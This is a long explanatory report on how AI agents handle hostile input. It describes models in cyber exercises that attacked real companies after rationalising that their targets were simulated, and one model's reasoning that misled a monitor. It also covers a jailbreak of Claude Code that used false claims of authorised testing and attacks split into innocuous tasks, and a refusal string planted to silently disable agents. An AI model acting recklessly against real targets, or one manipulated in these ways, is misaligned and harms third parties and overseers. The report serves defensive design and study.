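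Other groups have met the same problem. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that OpenAI's model correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The model also often attacked while it was uncertain, in some cases hitting a target it had earlier called probably real. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the break-in at Hugging Face, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 decided it was in a constructed task, which encouraged it to try solutions outside the scope. During the real break-in, OpenAI's agents had also correctly recognised their task as ExploitGym, a well-known public test, but the company they attacked was real.

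*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may suspect a test: its surroundings look artificial, or the task itself looks like something only a tester would set. A capture-the-flag exercise always gives the model the second reason. If the network is open, that suspicion is still correct, but the model can't use it to work out who owns the next server.

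The newer models also did better when Anthropic restarted them inside the old records, though not in all of them. Restarted at the point where Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23 percent of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never declined when restarted in the research model's record. Anthropic attributes some of the general improvement to training on tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training and now considers that a mistake.

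### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was simulated. The prompt had told them so, and such exercises often contain realistic detail. The newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which Anthropic took as grounds for cautious optimism. By August 31 it suspected motivated reasoning and recklessness, though it still partly blamed the faulty test set-up.

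The September assessment confirmed both suspicions. "Biased reasoning" means that a model interprets evidence in favour of what it is already doing, and "recklessness" means that it pursues a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims in July about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and only afterwards did the reruns and the tests with fresh copies. The research model rarely stopped in the reruns, which also weakened the July optimism.

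The charge of recklessness is better supported than the charge of biased reasoning, because it doesn't depend on what the models believed. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it described as real, and Mythos 5 went ahead about as often after admitting that its target might be real. The evidence for biased reasoning is more mixed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when the researchers called the question a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise, so its answers depended on more than the evidence. A tool that translates a model's internal activations into text gave a reading of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated. But the tool can produce false readings, and Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

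Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. AISI was more cautious about its own incident with Mythos 5, and said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), describes simulated versions of the incident, run with several models. A single record often contained statements that the services were real and statements that they were simulated, so people could quote it to argue either that the model knew or that it didn't. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning has the same problem, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

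Some of the bias may come from training, because models train largely in simulated environments, where "this is a simulation" is usually the right answer. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that a website was fake. Anthropic found no single cause for these excuses, which became rarer as training went on.

The September findings don't replace the operational explanation from July. They explain why the models didn't stop once the isolation had failed.

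### Instructions instead of claims

Anthropic recommends that prompts tell a model not to access the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet. The claim, unlike the instruction, gives the model a premise to reason from. If a website loads when there is supposedly no internet, the model can conclude that the website must be fake. It can then take a genuine certificate as a sign that the fake is a good one, and so treat evidence that should have made it stop as a reason to continue.

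An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone leaves the connection open by mistake, so a model should stop when a public website loads. But it could still conclude that the website is simulated and so doesn't count. A list of permitted systems leaves less room for that conclusion, because the model can check an address against the list without deciding what is real.

None of the reruns compared the two wordings. The nearest evidence is the user's note that stopped Opus 4.7 completely and the reminder that stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of runs. Both came late in the record, close to the decision. Since the reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, an instruction at the top of a run with nearly 2,000 actions may have little effect by the end. A harness could repeat the instruction before each connection to a new system, but the model might still not comply.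 OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was out of scope.

### When an attacker says it is only a test

Irregular and Anthropic told Claude in good faith that it was in a simulation, but an attacker can falsely tell it the same thing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation.

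Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a service or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own because security professionals ask for the same things. No copy could see the plan that combined the jobs into an attack, which was kept in the operators' software.

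Anthropic says the group was eventually detected because its activity was sustained. A model that processes one job at a time cannot detect such a pattern, but the company that runs the service can.

In this case, as in Irregular's environments, the false context made the model too willing to attack real targets. The motives were opposite, but the model received much the same message. Every honest tester also sends that message, truthfully, so a model that never believed it would be useless to them unless someone verified their identity by other means.

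### Why content cannot prove context

The cases suggest a general argument, which goes as follows:

1. During a run, a model learns about its surroundings only from its input, which consists of the prompt, the replies to its commands and its own earlier text.
2. Someone who controls enough of that input can make it read the same in a test and in the real world.
3. A model that receives the same input in two situations will act in the same way in both, or with the same probabilities.
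4. A model that relies on content alone therefore can't both attack in every authorised test and hold back in every real case that looks the same.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian applied the same reasoning to forged approvals in emails. The third step follows from how models work, so anyone who objects has to dispute one of the first two.

The first premise still holds for the research model's experiments, even though the model looked for evidence instead of accepting what it was given. Their results came back as replies, like everything else the model received, and whoever controlled the network could have written them. Training adds general knowledge, such as what a real certificate looks like, but nothing about who is running the current session.

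The second premise is only partly true today. Real conditions are hard to copy in a test. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looking after the crew of a simulated habitat at first noticed placeholder names and clocks that started at zero, flaws the researchers had to correct. But more realistic tests are possible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models suspected a test in simulated deployments at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

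An attacker who wants a real system to look like a test has an easier job than a tester who has to imitate the real world. The attacker can add a placeholder name or a banner that says "practice range". Such signs also occur by accident on the real internet. The research model counted a missing public storage folder and a suspiciously fast reply as evidence of a simulation.

Content can be good evidence that a situation is real, but it can't settle the matter when somebody else may have chosen it. In some runs, models did recognise reality. The research model identified a real company from its name, Opus 4.7 recognised from the start that the situation was real, and Gemini, according to Google, ended three intrusions after working out that the companies were real. In the reruns, however, Mythos 5 concluded from a single typed line that a host was live on the public internet, although there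 was no live host. Changing a company's name removed the research model's doubts just as easily.

Developers also can't fix the problem by making models suspicious of tests in general, because suspicion isn't always linked to the same behavior. In the cyber exercises, harmful actions went together with a belief that the environment was fake. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found the reverse in three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the other episodes.

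A model's judgement is still useful if it weighs how bad each mistake would be. Stopping a test wastes a run, while continuing on a real system harms an outsider. If the harm is 20 times as bad as the waste, the model should stop whenever it puts the chance that the target is real above 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent and kept going. Across such exchanges, it withdrew its admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 percent of the time.

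Two refusals in the habitat study show another way to handle the uncertainty. An attacker had told the agents that the crew list was only simulated. One agent refused because the plant behaved too consistently to be fake, but it was wrong, since the whole habitat was simulated. The other refused because whether the crew was real had no bearing on its duty. That answer is safe either way. An agent whose job is to attack can't use it, because it has to attack something. Its list of permitted targets has to come from a source that neither the targets nor an impostor can write to.

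## Test markers and exemption lists

Security teams use signals to tell a defence that some hostile material is expected, for example when they test a scanner or run a phishing drill. An in-band signal travels inside the content itself. An out-of-band signal, such as a penetration-testing agent's list of permitted targets, arrives through configuration, a user's identity or the network, where the hostile content's author can't write. Either type changes how the defence behaves, so an attacker may gain by forging or copying it.

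### A file that antivirus products agree to detect

Testing antivirus software with a real virus is dangerous. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European antivirus research institute EICAR, compares it to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector. EICAR instead distributes a harmless file of 68 plain-text characters that also works as a DOS program and prints a short message. Most antivirus products react to the file as if it were a virus and report it under an obvious name. Before vendors agreed on this file, most had their own test files, which other vendors' products did not detect.

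The definition requires the file to begin with the 68 characters, with only blank characters allowed after them, up to a total of 128 characters. A log that contains the 68 characters among other text is therefore not a test file. If a scanner reacted to them anywhere in a file, a stranger could type them into a web form and perhaps get the site's log quarantined.

According to the industry body AMTSO's guide *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), the EICAR test file is for checking that security software is installed and active. It doesn't measure how well a scanner recognises real malware, but it does follow the same route as a real threat. EICAR supplies copies inside one and two layers of zip archive, so customers can see how deep their scanner looks.

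### A string that made Claude stop

Since Claude 4, Anthropic's safety classifiers have been able to cut off a response while the model is still writing it. Software built on Claude has to handle the unfinished response, and its developers need a way to test this without writing a dangerous prompt. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave them a special string that triggered a refusal.

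The string also worked when somebody else wrote it. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an attacker could plant it, including form fields, documents that a model retrieves, tool output and shared chats. The refusals continued as long as the string stayed in the conversation history. A customer of a shared service could put it in their own session to stop a compliance bot from checking them. Some website owners used the string to keep Claude away from their pages, but aphyr's *Blocking Claude* reports that it worked only inside the HTML tag for code, and that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the latest version.

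clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, gives a first-hand account of an attack, written by the AI agent that suffered it. Someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". Every scheduled run that fetched the page then died without an error message. The logs recorded usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving, so its operator first removed its Wikipedia task. The failures continued, and finding the cause took about 12 hours. The operator then made the software replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the history left by earlier runs.

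This is one agent's account, but Anthropic's documentation now describes the same kind of silent failure. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. A batch job also records a refused request as a success. Olejnik explains in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that if a model auditing other systems stops before choosing a tool, it runs no tools and collects no evidence, yet the record can look like a normal completion.

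Anthropic has since withdrawn the string. It no longer appeared in Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* on May 13, 2026, and Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled it by that month. Refusals now come with a category and an explanation, which should make them easier to diagnose. Attackers can still try to provoke a refusal with forbidden text, as GuardBreaker did without any marker.

### The string beside the Shai-Hulud worm

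TeamPCP, the group behind the Shai-Hulud worm, published the worm's source code on GitHub on May 12, 2026. OX Security's first-hand account, *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*, reports that a contributor named agwagwagwa had the string on their own GitHub account, next to a modified copy of the worm. OX Security thought it was there to keep Claude Code from analysing the profile, and couldn't tell whether the contributor belonged to TeamPCP. SentinelLABS, however, wrote that the leaked source code itself carried the string to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

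Two detailed analyses of the worm's code don't mention the string. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) lists phrases that defenders can search for, but not this one. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes the program stage by stage without mentioning it. Dataminr, a threat intelligence company, says the attackers embedded refusal strings in repositories they controlled. This fits OX Security's account, although Dataminr attributes the strings to TeamPCP with more confidence than OX Security does.

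The string was therefore probably a trap for AI tools that visited the attackers' repositories, not part of the worm. A scanner examining an infected package would not have encountered it, but an agent investigating the package's origin might have. None of these companies reports testing the string, and Anthropic may already have disabled it by the time the code leaked.

### Why an alarm is safer to publish than a stop

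A component that reads a marker can't tell whether an honest tester or an attacker wrote it, so it has to respond to both the same way. The designer should therefore choose a response that does no harm when an attacker triggers it.

EICAR's file passes this test because an attacker who sends it sets off an alarm, which they could already do by sending an old virus. False alarms waste people's time, but publishing the file barely makes that problem worse. The refusal string fails the test because it stops the analysis, which many attackers want, whereas most want to avoid setting off an alarm.

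If a public string always stops the model from answering, attackers can add it to every file they send. A pipeline that treats unanswered files as clean will then let all of their malware through, while one that holds unanswered files will have to examine each of them by other means.

Attackers can provoke refusals without Anthropic's string, but finding text that does so reliably can take many attempts, as Tracebit's researchers learned. The string spared attackers that search and also let them check whether a service was running on Claude.

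Developers can test refusals without a marker that strangers can copy. They could save a real refusal and replay it to their software without calling the model. A provider could also offer a test setting on the request. Someone who edits a talk page can add text for the model to read but can't change the request's settings.

### Mailboxes and senders that skip the filter

Microsoft's email service normally blocks mail that it identifies as malware or high-confidence phishing, even if the customer has put the sender on a safe list. Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations* describes exceptions for security operations mailboxes, where a security team collects suspicious mail to study, and for phishing drills, in which an outside company sends fake attacks to train staff.

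In either case the phishing and spam filters take no action, and Microsoft Defender doesn't block the links, open the attachments in a test environment or raise its default alerts. It also won't remove the message later, as it normally does when delivered mail turns out to be phishing. The malware filter stays on for drills, so only the security team's mailbox can receive malware.

An administrator exempts an existing mailbox by naming it. Microsoft doesn't accept distribution groups, so a single entry can't expose a whole list of people to unfiltered mail. The exemption depends on where a message is going, not on its content. Anyone who learns the address can send malware to it, but the security team wants such mail, and the exemption doesn't help the sender reach any other mailbox.

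A language model that sorts this mailbox is a hostile-input component. The entry shows that the organisation expects attacks through the mailbox, but the exposure is intended only if the designers also set the model's powers with those attacks in mind. Microsoft's policy can't set those powers, because it controls only what reaches the mailbox.

Drills are harder to identify because they go to ordinary inboxes. The administrator enters at least one domain and at least one sending IP address, and a message has to match one of each. The domain can come from the return address, which anyone can fake, or from a DKIM signature, which only someone with that domain's private key can produce. The IP address comes from the network connection, so an attacker who learns the whole entry still needs to send from a listed address.

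Microsoft Defender accepts any listed domain in combination with any listed address. If an organisation lists two drill companies, Defender will also accept a message that uses the first company's domain but comes from the second company's server. The maximum of 50 domains and ten address entries allows 500 combinations, and a single address entry can cover a range of machines.

At some organisations, mail leaves Microsoft's service for another security product and then comes back, which hides the original sender's address. Microsoft also warns administrators against making drills work again by adding the other product's address to the exemption list. All returning mail would then come from an exempt address, so anyone on the internet who impersonated the drill's domain could get past the spam filter.

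### Vetted access to less restricted models

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they were doing authorised security tests. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer security professionals wider access through verified accounts, so a customer has to support that claim before using the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, with terms updated on October 6, 2026, has three tiers:

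| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | Up to 25 |

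On most business plans, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns the access to a particular workspace or role. If an organisation exceeds the user limit of the Red Team or Specialized tier, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

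The terms also limit how long a stolen credential is useful. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access in Anthropic's developer console accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and after that it will accept no API keys. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys in the console. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, unless someone revokes it sooner. But a thief who still has access to the machine can steal the next key too.

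OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Access, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported the addition of Blue and Red tiers in August. Approved users don't get access to every model. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, will at first be available to only a small number of approved customers.

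The contract, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, ties approval to an organisation's ID, its API keys and specific users. Customers may not share these credentials with third parties. They must report suspected misuse immediately and tell OpenAI if facts in their application change. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers must cover third-party claims if someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, individuals who use the most permissive models have also needed phishing-resistant sign-in since June 1.

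Neither scheme removes every safeguard. OpenAI continues to block credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of third parties' systems. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Its programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so those for subjects such as biology still apply. Text about biological weapons planted in a file could therefore still prevent a malware analyst with Defense Access from getting a verdict on that file.

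Vetting establishes who the customer is, but not whether a target's owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approval doesn't authorise customers to work on systems they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set, but somebody still has to set that scope correctly. A harness therefore needs its own list of targets for each test, even on a vetted account.

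Keeping vetted credentials in penetration-testing agents is risky because many of these agents leave model keys where a hostile target can reach them. An attacker who stole a vetted account's key could gain access to a model with fewer restrictions.

### In-band and out-of-band signals compared

| Signal | Who can write it | What it changes | How long it lasts | If an attacker learns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
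| EICAR file | Anyone | The scanner raises an alarm | Indefinitely | No real gain; it is public |
| Refusal string | Anyone whose text reached Claude | Claude stopped responding | Until someone cleared the history; now disabled | They could stop any exposed service |
| Security mailbox | Email administrators | One mailbox receives unfiltered mail | Until an administrator removes it | They can send malware to the security team |
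| Phishing drill | Email administrators | Listed senders skip phishing checks and alerts | Until an administrator removes it | Little, unless they can send from a listed address |
| Vetted access | The AI company and the customer's administrators | Approved users meet fewer cyber safeguards | Until withdrawn; some keys expire within days | With a working credential, they get the wider access |

The out-of-band signals are safer mainly because the person who writes the hostile content can't also declare it harmless. Each signal also applies to only one mailbox, one set of senders or one group of users. An organisation can cancel its own entry without affecting anyone else, whereas a public marker works the same way for everyone until vendors change their products.

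In-band markers have practical advantages. EICAR's test file needs no configuration, works across vendors, and exercises the same scanner settings as a real virus. A phishing drill that bypasses the filters shows how staff respond to a fake message, but not whether the filters would have caught a real one. An organisation that wants to know both has to run some tests without the exemption.

Who can produce a signal matters more than where it sits. An email can carry both a return address, which proves almost nothing, and a DKIM signature, which an outsider can't validly create for a new message. A signed declaration can therefore be as trustworthy as a configuration entry, provided that software outside the model checks it and that the signature covers the exact content, so an attacker can't copy a valid signature onto something else.

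### Lists as targets

An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could exploit the exemption list by registering their own server as the source of a phishing drill. Their messages would then skip the phishing filters without setting off the default alerts. If an employee reported one, Defender would not open an investigation. If an administrator submitted it to Microsoft, they would get an automatic reply that the message was part of a drill and not a real threat. Defender would still mark each message as an override, but someone would have to look for the mark.

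Lists also go out of date. The settings for a drill contain no expiry date, so an entry can outlive the contract with the drill company. If that company gives up a rented server, the next customer may get a listed address and could then claim the listed domain as a return address. Microsoft strongly recommends that overrides be temporary, but leaves administrators to remove them. OpenAI's rule that customers report changed facts also depends on someone remembering that the application exists.

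Microsoft has already dealt with one broad type of exemption. Customers used to let phishing drills through with general mail rules, which could exempt far more than a drill required. When Microsoft introduced the advanced delivery policy, it announced that Defender would soon stop honouring such rules for high-confidence phishing. The policy's exemption list can still be abused, but it has fewer uses and its entries are easier to find.

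These weaknesses are a reason to keep exemption lists short and check them often, but not to replace them with in-band markers. An attacker needs control of an administrator's account or a listed server to abuse the drill list, whereas a Wikipedia account was enough to abuse the refusal string.

The same precautions apply to a hostile-input component. An entry that exempts a malware assistant's upload folder from a company's filters should name the component and the person responsible, and it should expire unless that person renews it. It should also leave on alerts about the assistant's own behaviour, such as connecting to an unknown address. If someone forgets to renew the entry, the filters start blocking samples and the analysts complain, which is much less harmful than a forgotten exemption that stays in force.

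## Designs that assume the reading component is already compromised

An exemption list controls what reaches a component, but not what an attacker can do once the component has read their text. Several designs assume that an attacker will eventually control any component that reads hostile input. They try to limit the blast radius, meaning everything the attacker can reach or damage from that component.

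### A disposable worker

Pasquini and colleagues, who broke into penetration-testing tools through the systems under test, also proposed an architecture to contain such attacks. They assume a determined attacker will eventually run code on the worker, the component that runs commands and interacts with the target. The operator can discard the worker at any time, and the rest of the system treats all its output as hostile.

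The worker holds no secrets, so an attacker who searches it finds no keys and no records of other clients. If one of its programs needs the key to a paid service, the request goes through the orchestrator, which adds the key. The worker also has no access to the host computer's network and as few system privileges as possible, which makes it harder for an attacker to break out onto the operator's machine.

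The orchestrator, which holds the keys and the plan, runs in a different container and on a different part of the network from the worker. This keeps the worker from reaching controls meant only for the operator's screen. The orchestrator and worker share no folders, because an attacker could rewrite the tool's own code if a program file were misplaced in a shared folder, or could leave a harmful script there for the operator to open.

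Only two channels connect the worker and the orchestrator. The orchestrator uses the command channel to send a command and receive its output. The main danger is that the orchestrator's own code might paste that output into a shell command or a database query, which would let the attacker run commands on the orchestrator. The model uses the file channel to request one file at a time. The orchestrator copies the file into an isolated folder, where a person or a program can inspect it before anything uses it.

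The orchestrator should run as few tools as possible itself. Even a tool that only saves reports can be dangerous, since a file name containing "../" may cause it to write outside the reports folder and overwrite a startup file.

All of the worker's traffic passes through an outbound proxy, a separate program that checks each destination against a list. The orchestrator stores the list, so neither the worker nor the model can change it. The proxy also stops connections from programs the attacker runs directly. Guardrails on proposed commands never examine these programs. Pasquini and colleagues see little benefit in restricting ordinary commands inside the worker, because the worker contains nothing worth protecting.

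Scanners still need the extra privileges that make escape easier, so the design puts the network scanner nmap in its own container, where the model can set common options through a fixed interface but can't run other code. The interface leaves out nmap's option for running scripts, because an attacker could use it to run code with nmap's privileges.

Two problems remain. An attacker who controls the worker can still misuse it against any address the proxy permits, which may include thousands of machines in a test of a large company. The attacker can also plant false notes in the agent's long-term memory, which survives when the operator wipes the worker. Agents rarely create new skills (saved sets of instructions), so a person can approve each one, but they write memory entries too often for that. Pasquini and colleagues know of no reliable automatic check, so they advise sharing as little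 memory as possible between tests. They give no measurements of a tool built this way, so the design's effect on speed and on the number of flaws found is unknown.

### Keeping hostile text away from the planner

In that architecture, the model that plans the test still reads the target's replies. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them and stores it under names such as $VAR1.

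To summarise an email, the privileged model asks the controller to fetch the message and store it as $VAR1. It then asks for a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display $VAR2. It never reads the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email can't reach it. The controller can pass the quarantined model's answer directly to the privileged model only after checking that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories.

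Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also trick a user into pasting hostile text into the request.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address, and the privileged model then calls the correct tool but sends the document to that address.

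The Google DeepMind team built CaMeL to prevent this. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before anything reads untrusted data, and a special interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags. Bob's address came from the notes, so the policy can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

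CaMeL checks policies only as the plan runs, so a long plan can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check before the plan runs. Their software maps every path the plan could take, then searches for one that breaks a policy. If it finds one, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and revises the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

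### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. When the system combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. A model's answer gets the combined label of everything in its input, because nobody can tell which parts influenced it.

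Policies then use the labels to restrict what the agent can do. One policy allows an action with real consequences only if trusted data led to it. Another lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy can't prevent a takeover, but it limits what a hijacked agent can leak.

Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner works one step at a time and can open a stored value if it needs to. Everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data, so the policies block most consequential actions. The planner can avoid this by asking a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The software forces the answer into that format and records the format in the label. A policy can then accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text.

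The restriction works because it limits how much information an attacker can pass to the planner. An answer from a list of k options carries at most log₂ k bits, which is one bit for a yes or no and about 3.3 bits for a choice of ten. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can choose the wrong option but can't write an instruction to the planner.

### The Rule of Two

Designers can also use a simpler rule that doesn't require tracking every value. According to Willison (2025), the Chromium browser's developers have used one since 2019. *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, allows code to combine no more than two of these: untrustworthy input, a programming language that permits memory errors, and high privilege. The Symantec unpacker that Ormandy attacked in 2016 had all three.

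Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to language models. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, it has to be supervised by a person or subject to another reliable check. An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

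Under Meta's rule, an agent needs supervision if it processes untrusted input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change state or communicate externally. A hostile-input component always has the first property, so its designer has to give up one of the other two to run it unsupervised. A malware assistant needs neither, because it only has to return a report. A penetration-testing agent has to act on external systems to attack them, so it has to do without access to private data, which is why secrets are kept off the worker. But a successful attack gives the agent access to the client's private data. It then has all three properties and needs supervision, at the point when the test has become most useful.

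Chromium's developers can also satisfy their rule by switching to a safer programming language. Designers of language model systems don't have that option, because no available model reliably separates instructions from data. They can borrow another Chromium technique, called normalization. A process with few privileges converts a complicated image file into a plain grid of pixels, and the privileged process accepts only that grid. An attacker who takes over the first process can still send the wrong picture, but can't send anything other than pixels.

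### Measured costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) compare CaMeL, with and without its policies, to Randori, their own agent, which always enforces its labels. They ran both on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The first column of figures shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| System and model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
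| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks even without policies. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan never used. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but CaMeL then completed only about half as many tasks. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because the test had only 16 tasks, each run three times. *AgentSys* (2026) found a similar pattern on AgentDojo, where no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29.97 percent of ordinary tasks and used more tokens than any other defence compared.

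Randori did better partly because its plan can declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data. Garby and colleagues call this endorsement, and both successful attacks exploited it. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement the attack fails, but the agent also can't carry out honest requests to act on a file's contents. To allow those requests and still stop the attack, it would have to judge whether the text itself was suspicious.

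Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons of this kind overstate the drawbacks of labels. Many products ask a person to approve every consequential action, so their agents need a lot of help to complete tasks. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break a policy. On AgentDojo with the older model o3-mini, the share of tasks completed without any approvals was 24.3 percent for an agent without labels, 50.1 percent for FIDES, and 59.1 percent for a new version of FIDES that plans around the policies.

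The new version also requires fewer approvals because it asks the user to vouch for data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. This doesn't work for an assistant that analyzes malware, because nobody should vouch for a malware sample.

How much a component loses under these designs depends mostly on whether its next step depends on hostile text. A simple malware assistant follows the same steps for every file, so it can use CaMeL's approach and lose little. An assistant that reads one function before choosing the next does depend on the text, but a bad choice does little harm if the assistant can only request more code from the decompiler. A penetration-testing agent chooses almost every step based on the target's replies, and most of those steps have consequences. Strict labels would constantly block it or require approval,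 so the disposable worker suits it better.

Writing the whole plan in advance is possible even for some unpredictable tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. To allow for what might appear on the screen, the plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance that leading models achieve without this protection.

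### Gaps in the tracking

Labels protect a system only where the software tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found several mistakes in CaMeL, including one that let a program reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. Suppose the program starts with "rich = yes" and changes this to "no" if a bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret when the program changes it, but not when the program skips the change. If the balance is high, the value stays an unmarked "yes", which the program can email to anyone.

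CaMeL can also leak data through its retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter and doesn't track labels. When a policy blocks a plan, the loop tries again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can cause many attempts can recover the whole secret.

These leaks matter less for a malware assistant that holds no secrets. A third mistake is more relevant because it affects integrity. When a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the value could lose its untrusted label. A harness that builds reports from a template could make the same mistake with a line from a malware sample.

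Garby and colleagues wrote Randori in their own small programming language and used a proof checker to verify that untrusted data can't influence trusted results unless the program endorses it. The proof rules out mistakes like those in CaMeL, but developers still have to label each source correctly and put a check in front of each dangerous tool.

### What none of these designs protects

A malware assistant with no secrets, no tools and perfect labels can still report that a malicious file is harmless. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for email, where a hostile message can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Meta lists misinformation in the agent's response among the problems its rule doesn't solve.

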